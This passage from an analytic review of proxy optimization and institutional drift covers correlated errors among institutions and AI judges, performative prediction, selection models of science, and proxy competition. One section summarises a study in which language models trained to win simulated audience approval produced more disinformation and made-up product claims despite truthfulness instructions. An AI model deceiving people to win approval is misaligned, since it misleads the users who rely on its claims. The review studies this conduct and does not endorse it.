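### Many institutions with shared errors

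So far there has been one measure and one error. In a society, many institutions assess the same people, firms or policies, and their errors may cancel out. Suppose n institutions each make an error with variance 1, and any two errors have correlation r. The average of the errors then has variance

r + (1 − r)/n

With 100 institutions, the variance is 0.01 if the errors are independent and about 0.31 if r is 0.3. Adding more institutions shrinks only the second term, so the variance never falls below r. Dividing 1 by the variance gives the number of institutions with independent errors that would give the same variance, which is about three for 100 institutions at r = 0.3.

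If the goal also has variance 1 and all the variables are normally distributed, an option with an average score of m has an expected goal value of m/2 when one institution does the scoring. With a hundred institutions, the expected value is 0.99m if their errors are independent and 0.77m if the errors have a correlation of 0.3. Correlated errors therefore reduce the benefit of having many institutions, but in this model they don't make optimization harmful.

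If the institutions' errors are independent but have heavy, power-law tails, their average has a tail with the same exponent, so under extreme enough selection a single huge error still determines who ranks first. Using the median instead would prevent that, unless half or more of the institutions share the error.

Institutions often decide separately instead of averaging their scores. If five employers each wrongly reject a given applicant with probability 0.2, all five do so about once in 3,000 cases when their errors are independent, but once in five when they all use the same model.

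Buying separately trained models may not prevent shared mistakes. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) distinguishes two sources of error in models trained on one dataset. Another training run may avoid a mistake caused by random choices during training. But if the data contain nobody like an applicant, all the models may reject her, and only more data will help.

### Do AI models make the same mistakes?

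*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, against the 33 percent expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants. When each firm ranked applicants with a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent of them got no interview anywhere. With random rankings, the figure would be 0.3 percent. But shared errors may not explain the whole gap, because firms that judged perfectly would also agree on whom to reject.

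Several recent studies measure r directly, mostly by having models judge answers or classify text. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 among nine models from seven families, which makes them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more similarly correlated models would not raise that number above about 2.6. Human panels were about twice as independent.

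The newest models look worse on this measure. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges built from five small open-weight models, but 0.56 among GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Although those three come from different companies, together they count as about 1.4 independent judges.

A panel with a low effective number can still be useful. A majority vote of the same three models was right 93.3 percent of the time, compared with 91.5 percent for a more independent panel of 11 models of mixed strength. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which concerns product data for online shops, 21 judges were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones, yet the panel outperformed each individual judge. Kohli's panel, however, did no better than its best member.

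*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) questions whether such correlations show that the models are too alike, since models may fail together because some questions are hard. When Jo and colleagues accounted for how hard each question was, most of the excess correlation on two large benchmarks disappeared, and some of it turned slightly negative.

However, they had to infer difficulty from the questions that models got wrong. If every model has the same blind spot, this method counts the questions it affects as hard and finds no shared error. Hossain and colleagues instead measured difficulty by how the weaker open-weight models performed, and the correlation among leading models barely changed.

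The cause of the correlation doesn't affect the variance formula, because averaging can't remove a shared error, whether it comes from shared training or a hard question. The remedy does depend on the cause, because more varied models could reduce errors from shared training but would do little about questions that are hard for every model.

Models should also be compared with people, since human institutions were never fully independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three older models, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. By the formula, a hundred human forecasters are equivalent to between three and nine independent ones, and a hundred forecasters whose errors were as correlated as those models' would be equivalent to 1.3.

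All these correlations are between models, and institutions that use the same model may still differ in their records, staff and rules. Spiro used 179 questions on the forecasting site Metaculus that were open before and after ChatGPT's launch to look for signs that the models' errors had spread to people. People's forecasts moved toward the models' answers, but no more than movement toward the truth would explain.

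The study had only about a 23 percent chance of detecting an influence as small as the one it estimated. Metaculus forecasters also had little reason to copy the models, because the forecasters were far more accurate. An employer or public agency with less expertise may defer to a model more readily.

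## What happens when conditions change and the system never settles?

The error models assume that a measure goes wrong in the same way no matter how hard people optimize it. In M = G + ξ, officials can select more and more strictly on test scores without changing the distribution of ξ. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell likewise hold the shapes of U and C fixed while the robot works. Both models describe a stationary environment, one whose statistical regularities stay the same while actors optimize.

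This is an odd assumption in work named after Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that regularities break down once someone uses them for control. A year later the economist Robert Lucas made a related argument, known as the Lucas critique, about the statistical models governments used to compare policies. Such models are based on how people behaved under past policies, but behavior depends partly on what people expect the government to do, so a new policy can change the relationship the forecast relies on. Suppose firms hire more when prices rise because they mistake inflation for higher demand. If the government keeps inflation permanently high, they learn the difference and the extra hiring stops. Lucas wanted economists to build their models from things that policy does not change, such as people's preferences.

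Gamba and Hennessy give a small example from credit scoring in *Manipulable Data, Goodhart's Law, and Credit Risk Prediction*. A lender has records of past borrowers who did not know they would be scored by a formula. The lender uses these records to estimate how well some financial ratio predicts repayment, then announces the formula. New borrowers inflate the ratio, at some cost to themselves. When the lender re-estimates the formula on the new data, the intercept, the slope or both are lower. The estimates stay the same only if the ratio never predicted repayment, so in this model Goodhart's law affects only informative measures.

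### Predictions that change what they predict

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) presents a general theory of such cases. A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the outcome. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default charges her a high interest rate, which makes her more likely to default. In the paper's notation, D(θ) is the distribution of data that appears after someone deploys a model with settings θ. Developers usually respond to shifting data by retraining, so the theory covers a loop in which they fit a model to the latest data, deploy it and refit it to the data that result.

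Whether the loop settles depends on three numbers:

- ε is how far the data move when the model's settings change by one unit.
- β is how strongly a change in the data alters the direction in which training pushes the model.
- γ is how sharply the prediction loss curves upward around the model's best settings.

Each round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If ε < γ/β, this ratio is below 1 and every starting point leads to the same stable model. With a ratio of 0.5, for instance, ten rounds remove more than 99.9 percent of the initial distance.

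Without this condition, retraining can fail even in very simple cases. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least one half and 1 whenever it predicts less, so with retraining the prediction alternates between 1 and 0 forever. They also show that retraining can fail even when ε is small if the loss is too flat, because a slight change in the data can send the model to the opposite extreme.

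A stable model accurately predicts the world its own predictions have produced, which may be a worse world. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate stability with a biased coin, and the same mathematics can describe two groups of borrowers. Suppose 70 percent of the first group and 30 percent of the second would repay if nobody made predictions, and each prediction shifts the group's repayment rate by 0.2 times the prediction's distance from 50 percent. A prediction of 70 percent then raises the first group's rate from 70 to 74 percent. Retraining settles on predictions of 75 and 25 percent, which are exactly right. The lender sees no error to correct, although the second group now repays less often than it would have without the predictions.

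The stable model also doesn't have the lowest error. Under Perdomo and colleagues' formula, the lender would minimize its error by predicting about 83 and 17 percent. The actual rates would be about 77 and 23 percent, so these predictions are exaggerated, but they push the outcomes further apart and so make them easier to predict. Prediction accuracy is itself a proxy here, and optimizing it harder widens the gap between the groups, so convergence doesn't rule out harm.

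The theory also only partly relaxes the assumption of a stationary environment. The data can respond to the model, but deploying the same model at two different times must produce the same data. A survey, *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023), describes extensions in which the data's response depends on the past, influence spreads through networks, or inaccurate predictions make people trust the predictor less. Retraining still converges in these extensions if the responses are weak enough in the relevant sense. According to *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026), the standard results still require the data's sensitivity to be small relative to the curvature of the loss.

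The same condition appears when language models train on text that earlier models wrote. The 2023 survey reports a proof that this retraining converges if the share of generated data is small enough. With a larger share, the proof no longer applies, and models may lose some of the variety in the original text, a loss researchers call model collapse.

### Ten institutions that would each settle alone

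These convergence conditions are harder to meet when several institutions respond to the same people. Suppose one university resets its admissions cutoff every year, measured in points above a baseline. Applicants prepare harder when the cutoff is high, so the university sets each new cutoff at 1 plus 0.5 times the old one. The cutoff approaches 2 and stays there, because 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.

Now suppose there are ten universities and applicants prepare with all of them in mind. Each university sets its new cutoff at 1 plus 0.15 times the sum of all ten old cutoffs. Any one of them alone would settle at about 1.18. But if all ten start level, each cutoff follows

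new cutoff = 1 + 1.5 × old cutoff

and the combined strength of 1.5 makes the cutoffs grow without limit.

| Year | One university, strength 0.5 | Each of ten universities, strength 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 4.75 |
| 4 | 1.88 | 8.13 |
| 5 | 1.94 | 13.19 |
| 6 | 1.97 | 20.78 |

Each university in the second case responds less strongly than the single university in the first. An auditor who examined them one at a time would find ten stable procedures. Instability also appears abruptly as universities join. Three universities settle at 1.82, five at 4 and six at 10, but seven never settle.

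If scores cannot exceed 100, the ten cutoffs reach that ceiling in the tenth year and stop. So an unbounded model that never settles may describe a bounded world that settles at an extreme. The test is then useless for choosing among the applicants who reach the ceiling, because they all have the same score.

Narang, Faulkner and colleagues (2022), in *Multiplayer Performative Prediction*, prove a general condition for such groups. They define

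ρ = √Σ(βᵢγᵢ/α)²

where γᵢ is how strongly institution i's data respond to everyone's rules, βᵢ is how strongly those data affect its training, and α is the curvature that Perdomo and colleagues call γ. If ρ is below 1, simultaneous retraining converges to a single stable state, and the distance to it shrinks by at least a factor of ρ each round. In the university example, with squared error as the loss, each term is 0.15 × √10, or about 0.47. Squaring ten of these, adding them and taking the root gives 1.5.

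When ρ is above 1, the guarantee no longer holds, but the system may still be stable. Suppose higher cutoffs at five of the ten universities lower scores by as much as higher cutoffs at the other five raise them, perhaps because they discourage applicants from preparing at all. ρ is still 1.5, but the two effects cancel, and every cutoff reaches 1 in the first year and stays there. Many weak influences add up to instability when they push in the same direction, which is more likely when institutions copy one another or buy the same model.

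### Feedback that corrects itself

Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, seem to reach a more hopeful result. In their model, several agents forecast the same outcome, as hedge funds forecast a price, and each influences that outcome to a degree that might reflect its capital. They prove that, under some technical conditions, the forecasts converge if the agents learn slowly enough, however large their combined influence is. Narang and colleagues also study small updates, but their guarantees still require ρ < 1.

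The two results differ because the feedback runs in opposite directions. In Piliouras and Yu's model, a higher forecast lowers the outcome, much as a forecast of congestion sends drivers to other roads. Suppose ten traffic apps each reset their forecast to 1 minus 0.15 times the sum of all ten. Starting from 0, the forecasts go to 1, −0.5, 1.75 and −1.63, swinging more and more widely around the stable value of 0.4. If each app moves only halfway toward its new forecast, the forecasts go to 0.5, 0.38 and 0.41, and soon settle at 0.4.

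With half steps, the universities' cutoffs still diverge because the feedback reinforces itself, but they grow by a factor of 1.25 a year instead of 1.5. Gradual rollouts and cautious updates can therefore eliminate one kind of instability but only delay the other.

Even with self-correcting feedback, a system may never settle: with twenty traffic apps, half steps produce a swing between 0 and 0.5 that persists indefinitely. Piliouras and Yu prove a stronger result for their own model. When forecasts combine two features, any fixed learning rate has a level of combined influence beyond which the system becomes chaotic, meaning that it follows exact rules but tiny differences at the start can lead to very different paths. Adding agents can raise their combined influence to that level, however cautious each agent is.

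In one of their simulations, with a learning rate of 0.05 and a combined influence of 14, the forecasts and the prediction error jump around without settling. By their update formula, the stable forecast of 0.7 already stops attracting nearby forecasts once combined influence passes about 8.5. The chaos persisted when the agents estimated their errors from small samples, so it does not depend on perfect information.

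Neither paper shows that people end up further from what they want, because both measure success only by each predictor's own loss. Narang and colleagues leave open the theoretical question of how their stable states compare with the best outcome for everyone. A chaotic system also does not fit the usual picture of drift well, because it keeps returning close to earlier states. These results support the narrower conclusion that testing institutions separately cannot establish that they are stable together.

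### Designers who expect manipulation

A designer who knows how people will respond can allow for it in advance. As *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) points out, performative prediction mostly treats the response as a smooth change in the data and doesn't model what people gain by responding. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) do include those gains in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*. They start with clean past data and assume that future applicants will manipulate their records at a known cost. Their procedure works out how much manipulation each candidate formula would provoke, then scores the formula on data altered by that amount. They prove that the resulting predictions are manipulation-proof.

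Suppose a lender's formula adds 2 points for each unit of reported income, each point is worth 1 to the borrower, and inflating the report by m units costs her 2m². She gains 2m and does best with m = 0.5, which raises her score by 1. Every borrower faces the same calculation, so every score is 1 too high. The lender can subtract 1 from each score and predict repayment as well as before.

In this outcome, everyone manipulates and nobody gains. Each borrower spends 0.5 on inflating her report, yet if she stopped, the lender would score her 1 point too low. Hennessy and Goodhart describe the manipulation as futile, and find that designers who ignore its cost to borrowers choose formulas that lead to too much of it. The proxy no longer matches any borrower's true income but still predicts it just as well, so the harm is entirely wasted effort, which a model that tracked only predictive accuracy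 would leave out.

The correction depends on knowing the costs. If new software cuts the cost of inflating a report to a quarter, the same borrower inflates hers by 2 units and raises her score by 4, but the lender still subtracts only 1. The designer now assumes that the costs stay the same, instead of the data. Lucas recommended this change, and it is usually an improvement, but costs can change too. Hennessy and Goodhart show that standard cross-validation, which tests a formula on a held-back part of the old data, fails to detect this kind of bias, because the held-back records are as free of manipulation as the rest.

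The cost of manipulation may also vary from person to person. In Gamba and Hennessy's model, only the borrower knows her own cost, so the lender can't tell a good borrower from one who can manipulate at low cost, and subtracting the same amount from every score no longer corrects them. Suppose borrowers can only inflate the ratio by a fixed amount or leave it alone. If the ratio predicts repayment strongly enough, the lender does best by rewarding it more heavily than unmanipulated data would justify. Every borrower then has a reason to inflate, so subtracting the same amount from every score works again.

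Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2018) modelled people's incentives explicitly in *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* and tested their approach in a large field experiment in Kenya. They report that it produces rules that remain stable under manipulation even when people know exactly how the rules work.

None of these designers faces rival institutions. When several institutions act on the same population, foresight about one's own influence may not help. Suppose each of the ten universities correctly predicts how its own new cutoff will affect scores, but assumes that the other nine will keep last year's cutoffs. The cutoffs then grow by a factor of about 1.59 a year, compared with 1.5 when the universities have no foresight. With only five universities, the system does settle, and the same foresight makes it settle sooner. To stop the growth, the ten would have to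 weaken their combined response, for example by agreeing on a limit.

### A wrong path to the right end state

Researchers often study a model by finding its equilibrium, a state it stays in once reached, and ignoring how it gets there. A coding error in *The natural selection of bad science*, the simulation of laboratories competing on publications, shows how much this can miss.

Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, rebuilt the simulation from its written description. The programmer didn't look at the original code until the new version worked. Four of the five results figures matched in their overall pattern, and in two of those the final values agreed to within 1 percent. The two versions disagreed on the fifth figure, which covered runs in which laboratories could pass on both their level of effort and their replication rate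 (how often they repeat an existing study instead of testing a new hypothesis).

The original program was supposed to use each laboratory's own replication rate when choosing that laboratory's next study, but it mistakenly used the starting rate of 1 percent every time. A laboratory's replication rate could therefore mutate without affecting its success. The slow rise in replication in the published figure was an artifact of how the program handled mutations near zero.

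In the corrected version, the replication rate climbs to nearly 100 percent after about 730,000 steps and then collapses. As in the original, effort declines and the chance that a laboratory reports a false effect as real rises to about 0.67. Smaldino and Richard McElreath, who wrote the original paper and later joined the team replicating it, could keep their conclusion that replication does not prevent the decline in effort.

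The path is still very different. Replication peaks almost three quarters of the way through the million steps that the original runs lasted. At the peak, nearly every laboratory is checking earlier results because careless replications have become an easy way to publish, though an observer might mistake this for reform. Once effort falls far enough, careless new studies become more rewarding, since a new positive result earns more than a replication, and the laboratories switch to them.

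The equilibrium in this case was correct even though the path was wrong, so a finding about where selection leads can survive a serious mistake about how it gets there. But the replication boom did not appear in the equilibrium, so a reformer who looked only at the equilibrium could not have known that a rising replication rate might be a symptom of the decline. Neither version converts steps into years.

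### Whether people have time to act

Gradual loss of control is a claim about how a system changes over time, so an end state can support only part of it. An equilibrium can show where the pressures in a model lead if nothing outside the model interferes, but not how long the change takes, whether conditions improve first, or whether early warnings would be visible.

In the university example, the cutoff settles at 10 with six universities but keeps rising without limit with seven. Yet after five years the cutoffs are still fairly close, at 4.1 and 5.5. The yearly increases are a better clue, because they shrink with six universities (1, 0.9, 0.81) and grow with seven (1, 1.05, 1.10). Random variation in real data could easily hide such a small difference for years.

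Systems with the same long-run outcome can also leave people very different amounts of time to respond. Suppose officials notice a problem when the cutoff passes 5, need five years to agree on a limit, and must act before it passes 20. With seven universities, the cutoff passes 5 in year 5 and 20 in year 15, so they have ten years and succeed. With ten universities, it passes 5 in year 4 and 20 in year 6, so they have only two years and are too late. An analysis of long-run outcomes would put both cases in the same category, but the officials succeed only if the time between the first clear sign and the deadline is longer than the time they need to respond.

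*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) applies equilibrium analysis to human work. Kulveit and colleagues think institutions keep serving people because they depend on that work. Imas and colleagues, writing at Google DeepMind, model competing firms that hire people, rent copies of an AI system, or do both. Competence raises a firm's output per worker at every size, while coordination determines how well that output holds up as the firm grows. They find the equilibrium for each level of AI capability and compare these equilibria.

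Human employment declines gradually when AI replaces people inside mixed firms. In one example, raising the AI's competence from 3 to about 3.3 smoothly reduces the number of employed specialists from 4.58 (the model allows fractions of a worker) to zero. But employment falls suddenly when people and AI work in separate firms. In another example, all twelve specialists keep their jobs as AI coordination improves from 0.80 to about 0.85. All-AI firms then become cheaper, the human firms disappear, and all twelve specialists lose their jobs at once.

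If a mixed workforce does better than the average of an all-human and an all-AI one, firms mix people and AI, and employment declines gradually. If it does worse, firms specialize and the decline is sudden. Imas and colleagues add that improvements in AI can turn the first situation into the second, so a slow decline in employment could end in a collapse. A forecaster who extended the early trend would then predict the wrong date.

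In the sudden case, officials could see the threshold approaching if they watched wages, but not if they watched only the number of jobs. Once AI-only firms are operating, the human wage in Imas and colleagues' formula equals the cost of running one AI copy, multiplied by the output per worker of the best human firm and divided by the output per copy of the best AI firm. The wage can't fall below what people could get outside these firms. Suppose that outside amount and the cost of a copy are both 1, and the best human firm produces 10 per worker. As the best AI firm improves from 5 to 8 to 9.9 per copy, the wage falls from 2 to 1.25 to 1.01 while everyone stays employed. At 10.1, nobody is employed, because the formula would put the wage below 1.

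The warning from wages depends on the model's assumption that markets are perfectly competitive. Long contracts or minimum wages could hide the warning, though they might also slow the layoffs. Imas and colleagues stress that their scenarios are not forecasts. The model has no misleading proxy, and its equilibria maximize total economic surplus, so people can lose their work in it without any Goodhart effect.

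"Gradual" and "sudden" in this model also describe change relative to AI capability, not time. The smooth decline from 4.58 specialists to zero takes a 10 percent gain in competence. The decline would take about ten months if competence grew by 1 percent a month, or one month if it grew by 10 percent. But a collapse that is sudden in the model could take years in practice, while contracts run out and customers change suppliers. The equilibrium doesn't include the speed of AI progress or the speed at which firms adjust, and both are needed to estimate how long people would have to respond.

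## Does the drift depend on how agents think and choose?

The firms in Imas and colleagues' model always hire the most profitable mix of people and AI. Economists often assume agents like these, who know their options and pick the best one. In many evolutionary models, by contrast, agents inherit habits, never reconsider them, and spread or disappear according to how well those habits score. Most real organizations fall somewhere between fully rational planners and myopic agents, which respond only to immediate reward.

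If drift appeared at only one of these extremes, it might be a product of how modelers imagine people and not of the proxies.

### Laboratories that never choose

Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, simulate 100 laboratories whose staff never cheat and never change their methods to suit the incentives. Each laboratory has a power W, which is its chance of detecting a true effect, and a level of effort e between 1 and 100, which represents the care it takes. In the basic version W stays at 0.8, effort starts at 75, and nobody repeats earlier studies. Each step of the simulation works like this:

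1. Each laboratory begins a study with probability 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ e, so careful laboratories begin fewer.
2. One hypothesis in ten is true. A true hypothesis gives a positive result with probability W, and a false one with probability W/(1 + (1 − W)e).
3. Journals publish every positive result and no negative ones.
4. The program picks ten laboratories at random and closes the oldest. It then picks another ten and copies the one that has published most. The copy has a 1 percent chance of a slightly different level of effort.

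A laboratory lasts about 100 steps on average. The formulas give these expected results over that time:

| Effort | Studies | True findings published | False findings published | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 63 | 5.0 | 2.8 | 36% |
| 15 | 76 | 6.1 | 13.8 | 69% |
| 1 | 100 | 8.0 | 60.0 | 88% |

A laboratory that makes the least effort publishes 68 findings, while one at the starting level of effort publishes about 8. When a copy of a laboratory makes slightly less effort than its parent, it publishes more and is more likely to be copied itself. Smaldino and McElreath averaged 50 runs of a million steps each and found that effort fell to very low levels. Kohrt and colleagues found the same in their replication.

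Smaldino and McElreath's work gives the clearest support for the claim that drift can happen without intent. They compare the drift to the evolution of giraffes' necks, which grew longer through selection without any giraffe stretching. They think real science probably mixes this kind of selection with some deliberate strategy, and that the available evidence can't separate the two.

The evidence that the drift does harm is more complicated. True findings also become more common in the table, rising from 5 to 8 per laboratory, because careless laboratories in this model detect true effects just as reliably and begin more studies. However, a smaller share of published findings is true. That is a serious loss if readers can't tell true findings from false ones, but a reader who could easily check findings would be better off with the careless laboratories. The model includes no readers, so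 it can't show how much harm the drift does.

Smaldino and McElreath also made some of the studies replications of earlier work. A laboratory whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times what it had gained by publishing. Effort fell more slowly, but it reached its minimum even when half of all studies were replications.

To see why, they compared fixed groups of careful and careless laboratories without evolution. With enough replication, the careful laboratories did better on average, but a few careless ones escaped detection by luck and had the highest scores. The program copies only the top scorer in each sample of ten, so these lucky few affect the outcome more than the average does. Replication's failure to stop the drift therefore probably depends in part on this copying rule.

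The real-world evidence fits the model only loosely. Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioral sciences, covering 1960 to 2011. On average, studies had a 24 percent chance of detecting a small effect, and this did not improve over the period, although methodologists kept urging researchers to use larger samples. The model predicts that methods will get worse in a field that starts out careful, but the flat trend shows only that poor methods persist under pressure to publish.

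Smaldino and McElreath expect their conclusion to hold as long as negative results are harder to publish or careless work is faster. They did not run a full sensitivity analysis, and they note that publication counts alone rarely decide a scientist's career.

### When careful work also pays

In that model, effort brings a laboratory nothing except fewer false positives, and journals don't reward those. Stewart and Plotkin (2020), in *The natural selection of good science*, add a second benefit. A laboratory that puts effort into theory can choose better hypotheses to test, and the chance that its hypothesis is true becomes

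(b₀ + b₁(e − 1))/e

Here b₀ is the chance without any theory and b₁ is the highest chance possible with theory. With b₀ = 0.01 and b₁ = 0.25, the chance is 1 percent at an effort of 1, 13 percent at 2 and almost 23 percent at 10.

Stewart and Plotkin ran 1,000 simulations of 100 laboratories in each of three settings, none of which included replication. When only weak hypotheses were available, effort fell to its minimum, as before. It also fell to its minimum when every laboratory could use strong hypotheses without having to work for them. But when laboratories had to work to find the strong hypotheses, effort rose, and false positives fell close to the lowest rate the field's methods allowed.

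The hypotheses that took no work failed to help because a laboratory could cut its effort and still have them. When good hypotheses take work, a laboratory that becomes slightly less careful tests more false ones. It still recognizes most of them as false, so it has fewer positive results to publish.

These laboratories reason no more than the original ones. They still inherit their methods and compete on publications, and journals still reject negative results. But selection now favors careful work, at least near the high-effort state, because it produces more publications. The steady decline in the first model therefore depended on the structural assumption that effort never helps a laboratory publish.

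The decline is still possible. Stewart and Plotkin find two stable states, one with high effort and one with minimal effort, and where a field ends up depends on where it starts. For many settings, more starting points lead to the high-effort state. That state exists only if good methods can make false positives rare enough, which with the numbers above means a lowest achievable rate of 8 percent or less.

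A calculation from their formulas shows how exposed the high-effort state is. Take a lowest false-positive rate of 4 percent, methods that miss no true effects, and the same time cost of effort as in Smaldino and McElreath's model. The expected number of publications per step is then:

| Effort | Publications per step |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.20 |
| 7 | 0.21 |

A laboratory with an effort of 1 declares every hypothesis true and publishes all of them, nearly five times as many as a careful laboratory. Careful laboratories don't reach this level because effort changes by only one unit at a time in the simulations. A laboratory that slips from 7 to 6 publishes slightly less, so selection pushes its effort back up. High effort is stable against small changes but not against a laboratory that jumps straight to an effort of 1, perhaps after seeing it succeed in another field.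 Stewart and Plotkin warn that low-effort publishing is probably a stable state in every field.

### Language models that compete for approval

Developers apply a similar selection when they train a language model on whichever of its answers people prefer. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether this makes models less honest. They had two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches, political campaign statements and social media posts about news stories.

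For each item, the model wrote competing messages. GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 people with different biographies, who each picked the message they preferred. El and Zou trained the model to produce the majority's choice, and in a second version they also trained it to predict the audience's reasons. They instructed the models to stay truthful throughout.

El and Zou then tested the models on 1,024 new items per task and used GPT-4o to check for five types of harm, such as disinformation and misleading sales claims. Harm increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone.

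The largest increase was in Qwen's social media posts, where disinformation rose from 1.66 to 4.79 percent, or from about 17 posts to 49. After training, Qwen won 57.5 percent of its contests against the original version. Llama was the exception, and disinformation in its posts fell from 7.78 to 5.53 percent after training.

Some of the large relative increases are small in absolute terms. Misleading claims in Qwen's sales pitches rose by 57 percent under the simpler training method, but that amounts to about five more pitches out of 1,024. The same training barely improved Qwen's ability to sell, since the trained model won only 50.08 percent of contests against the original. The extra dishonesty in that case can't have been a tradeoff for competitive success.

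The type of audience also matters. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described only by age, education, income and similar traits. The trained models won about as often as before, or more often. But harm fell in 7 of the 20 comparisons between a trained model and its original, compared with 2 of 20 with the first audience. Populist rhetoric and misleading sales claims increased with both audiences, but disinformation in campaign statements did not increase on average with the second.

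Competing for approval therefore doesn't always make these models less honest. It reinforces whatever the audience likes, and some audiences like false or inflammatory messages more than others do. Similarly, in the two models of science, the same pressure to publish raised or lowered effort depending on what effort could achieve.

El and Zou also showed pairs of product descriptions to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56 percent. The trained model was more persuasive to people as well as to the simulated audience. The test doesn't show that people reward false claims, and El and Zou note that real users may recognize and punish fabrications.

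The experiment covers only part of collective drift. Each model was trained on contests between its own messages, so no rival adapted to it, and training lasted one pass through the data. The experiment does show that selection for approval can produce deception in a system whose instructions forbid it, which supports the claim that drift can occur without intent.

### Agents who care about the goal

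In the first two models, laboratories have no view about what science is for. In *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* (Braganza, 2022), agents care about the goal and choose how hard to work.

The model treats the proxy and the goal as two directions separated by an angle γ. Each agent has a level of effort e and a practice angle θ, which describes what its way of working aims at. An angle of 0 means working only for the proxy, and an angle of γ means working only for the goal. The agent then produces:

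proxy value = e cos θ

goal value = e cos(γ − θ)

At every step, each agent adjusts its effort to get the most satisfaction, which has three parts:

- It gains g times its goal value, where g measures how much agents care about the goal.
- It gains or loses according to how far its proxy value is above or below a survival threshold. Falling short hurts 2.25 times as much as an equal success pleases.
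- It pays a cost of e²/t, where t is its talent and averages 10.

The level of competition, c, is the share of agents below the threshold. At c = 0.9, only the top tenth are above it. Each agent below the threshold has roughly a 10 percent chance of removal at each step. A newcomer replaces each removed agent and copies the practice angle of a randomly chosen agent above the threshold, with a random change of a couple of degrees. Braganza simulated 100 agents that started at random angles between 0 and γ, and ran the simulation ten times for each level of competition.

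With γ at 45° and no concern for the goal (g = 0), average goal value after 100 steps was highest when competition (c) was about 0.6. Agents had little reason to try when competition was weaker. When it was stronger, many saw no hope of reaching the threshold and gave up. Agents who worked mainly for the goal were the most likely to give up.

The conclusion that moderate competition is best depends more on how agents feel about winning and losing than on selection. When Braganza turned selection off, the best level of competition moved only from about 0.6 to about 0.7. But that optimum disappeared in a version where satisfaction rose linearly with the proxy and selection worked in proportion to it. The drift toward the proxy is more robust, because stronger competition still sped it up in that version.

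How much the drift harms the goal depends mainly on γ, the angle between the proxy and the goal. At 45°, an agent that works only for the proxy still contributes 71 percent of its effort to the goal, since cos 45° is about 0.71. If competition makes such agents work at least 42 percent harder, they produce more of the goal than agents who aim directly at it with the original effort. At 90°, work aimed only at the proxy does nothing for the goal. It does damage only above 90°, and at 120° each unit of effort destroys half a unit of the goal.

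Braganza tried angles (γ) from 0 to 180°, but nothing in the model determines which is right. The model predicts that agents drift toward the proxy, but whether a fully drifted population helps or damages the goal depends on γ, which is an input. Someone would have to measure γ in a real institution to find out.

Braganza next gave agents a moderate concern for the goal (g = 1) and ran the model for 10,000 steps. The drift stopped before agents became fully proxy-oriented, at about the same angle for every level of competition, so competition affected only how fast the population got there. The best level of competition fell to about 0.2, because fiercer competition now only discouraged agents. In more than 100 further runs with other parameters, only γ and g had much effect on where the drift ended.

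A simplified version of the model shows why it stops. Suppose γ is 45°, and an agent with talent 10 gains 1 from each unit of goal value and 1 from each unit of proxy value. Its best effort is then 5 × (cos(γ − θ) + cos θ), which gives:

| Practice angle | Effort | Proxy value | Goal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° (only the proxy) | 8.5 | 8.5 | 6.0 |
| 11.25° | 9.1 | 8.9 | 7.5 |
| 22.5° | 9.2 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
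| 45° (only the goal) | 8.5 | 6.0 | 8.5 |

An agent that works only for the proxy finds its work less worthwhile and puts less effort into it. It therefore scores lower than an agent at 11.25°, which works harder even though its practice produces the proxy less efficiently. Selection on the proxy favors 11.25°, so the drift stops there.

If agents could choose their own practice, they would pick 22.5°, the angle that satisfies them most. That is double the angle that selection favors, and in this simplified version it is double for any γ and any positive weights on the proxy and the goal. In Braganza's simulations, when agents could choose their practices as well as their effort, the population settled much faster and at an angle about twice as high. Giving agents more control over how they work therefore reduced the drift away from the goal, provided they cared about it.

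The agents still ended up well short of the goal. Braganza calls this lock-in because every agent values the goal and knows that it is contributing less than it could, but would fall behind if it changed while others compete on the proxy. So drift can continue even when all the agents care about the goal and regret drifting from it.

The restraint also depends on the assumption that every agent cares about the goal equally. Newcomers care just as much as the agents they replace, so selection can never reduce g. If agents instead differed in how much they care and passed this on, selection could change g. In the simplified version, an agent that chooses its own practice has a proxy value of 5 × (1 + g cos γ). Raising g from 0 to 1 raises this value from 5 to about 8.5 when γ is 45°, but lowers it from 5 to 2.5 when γ is 120°.

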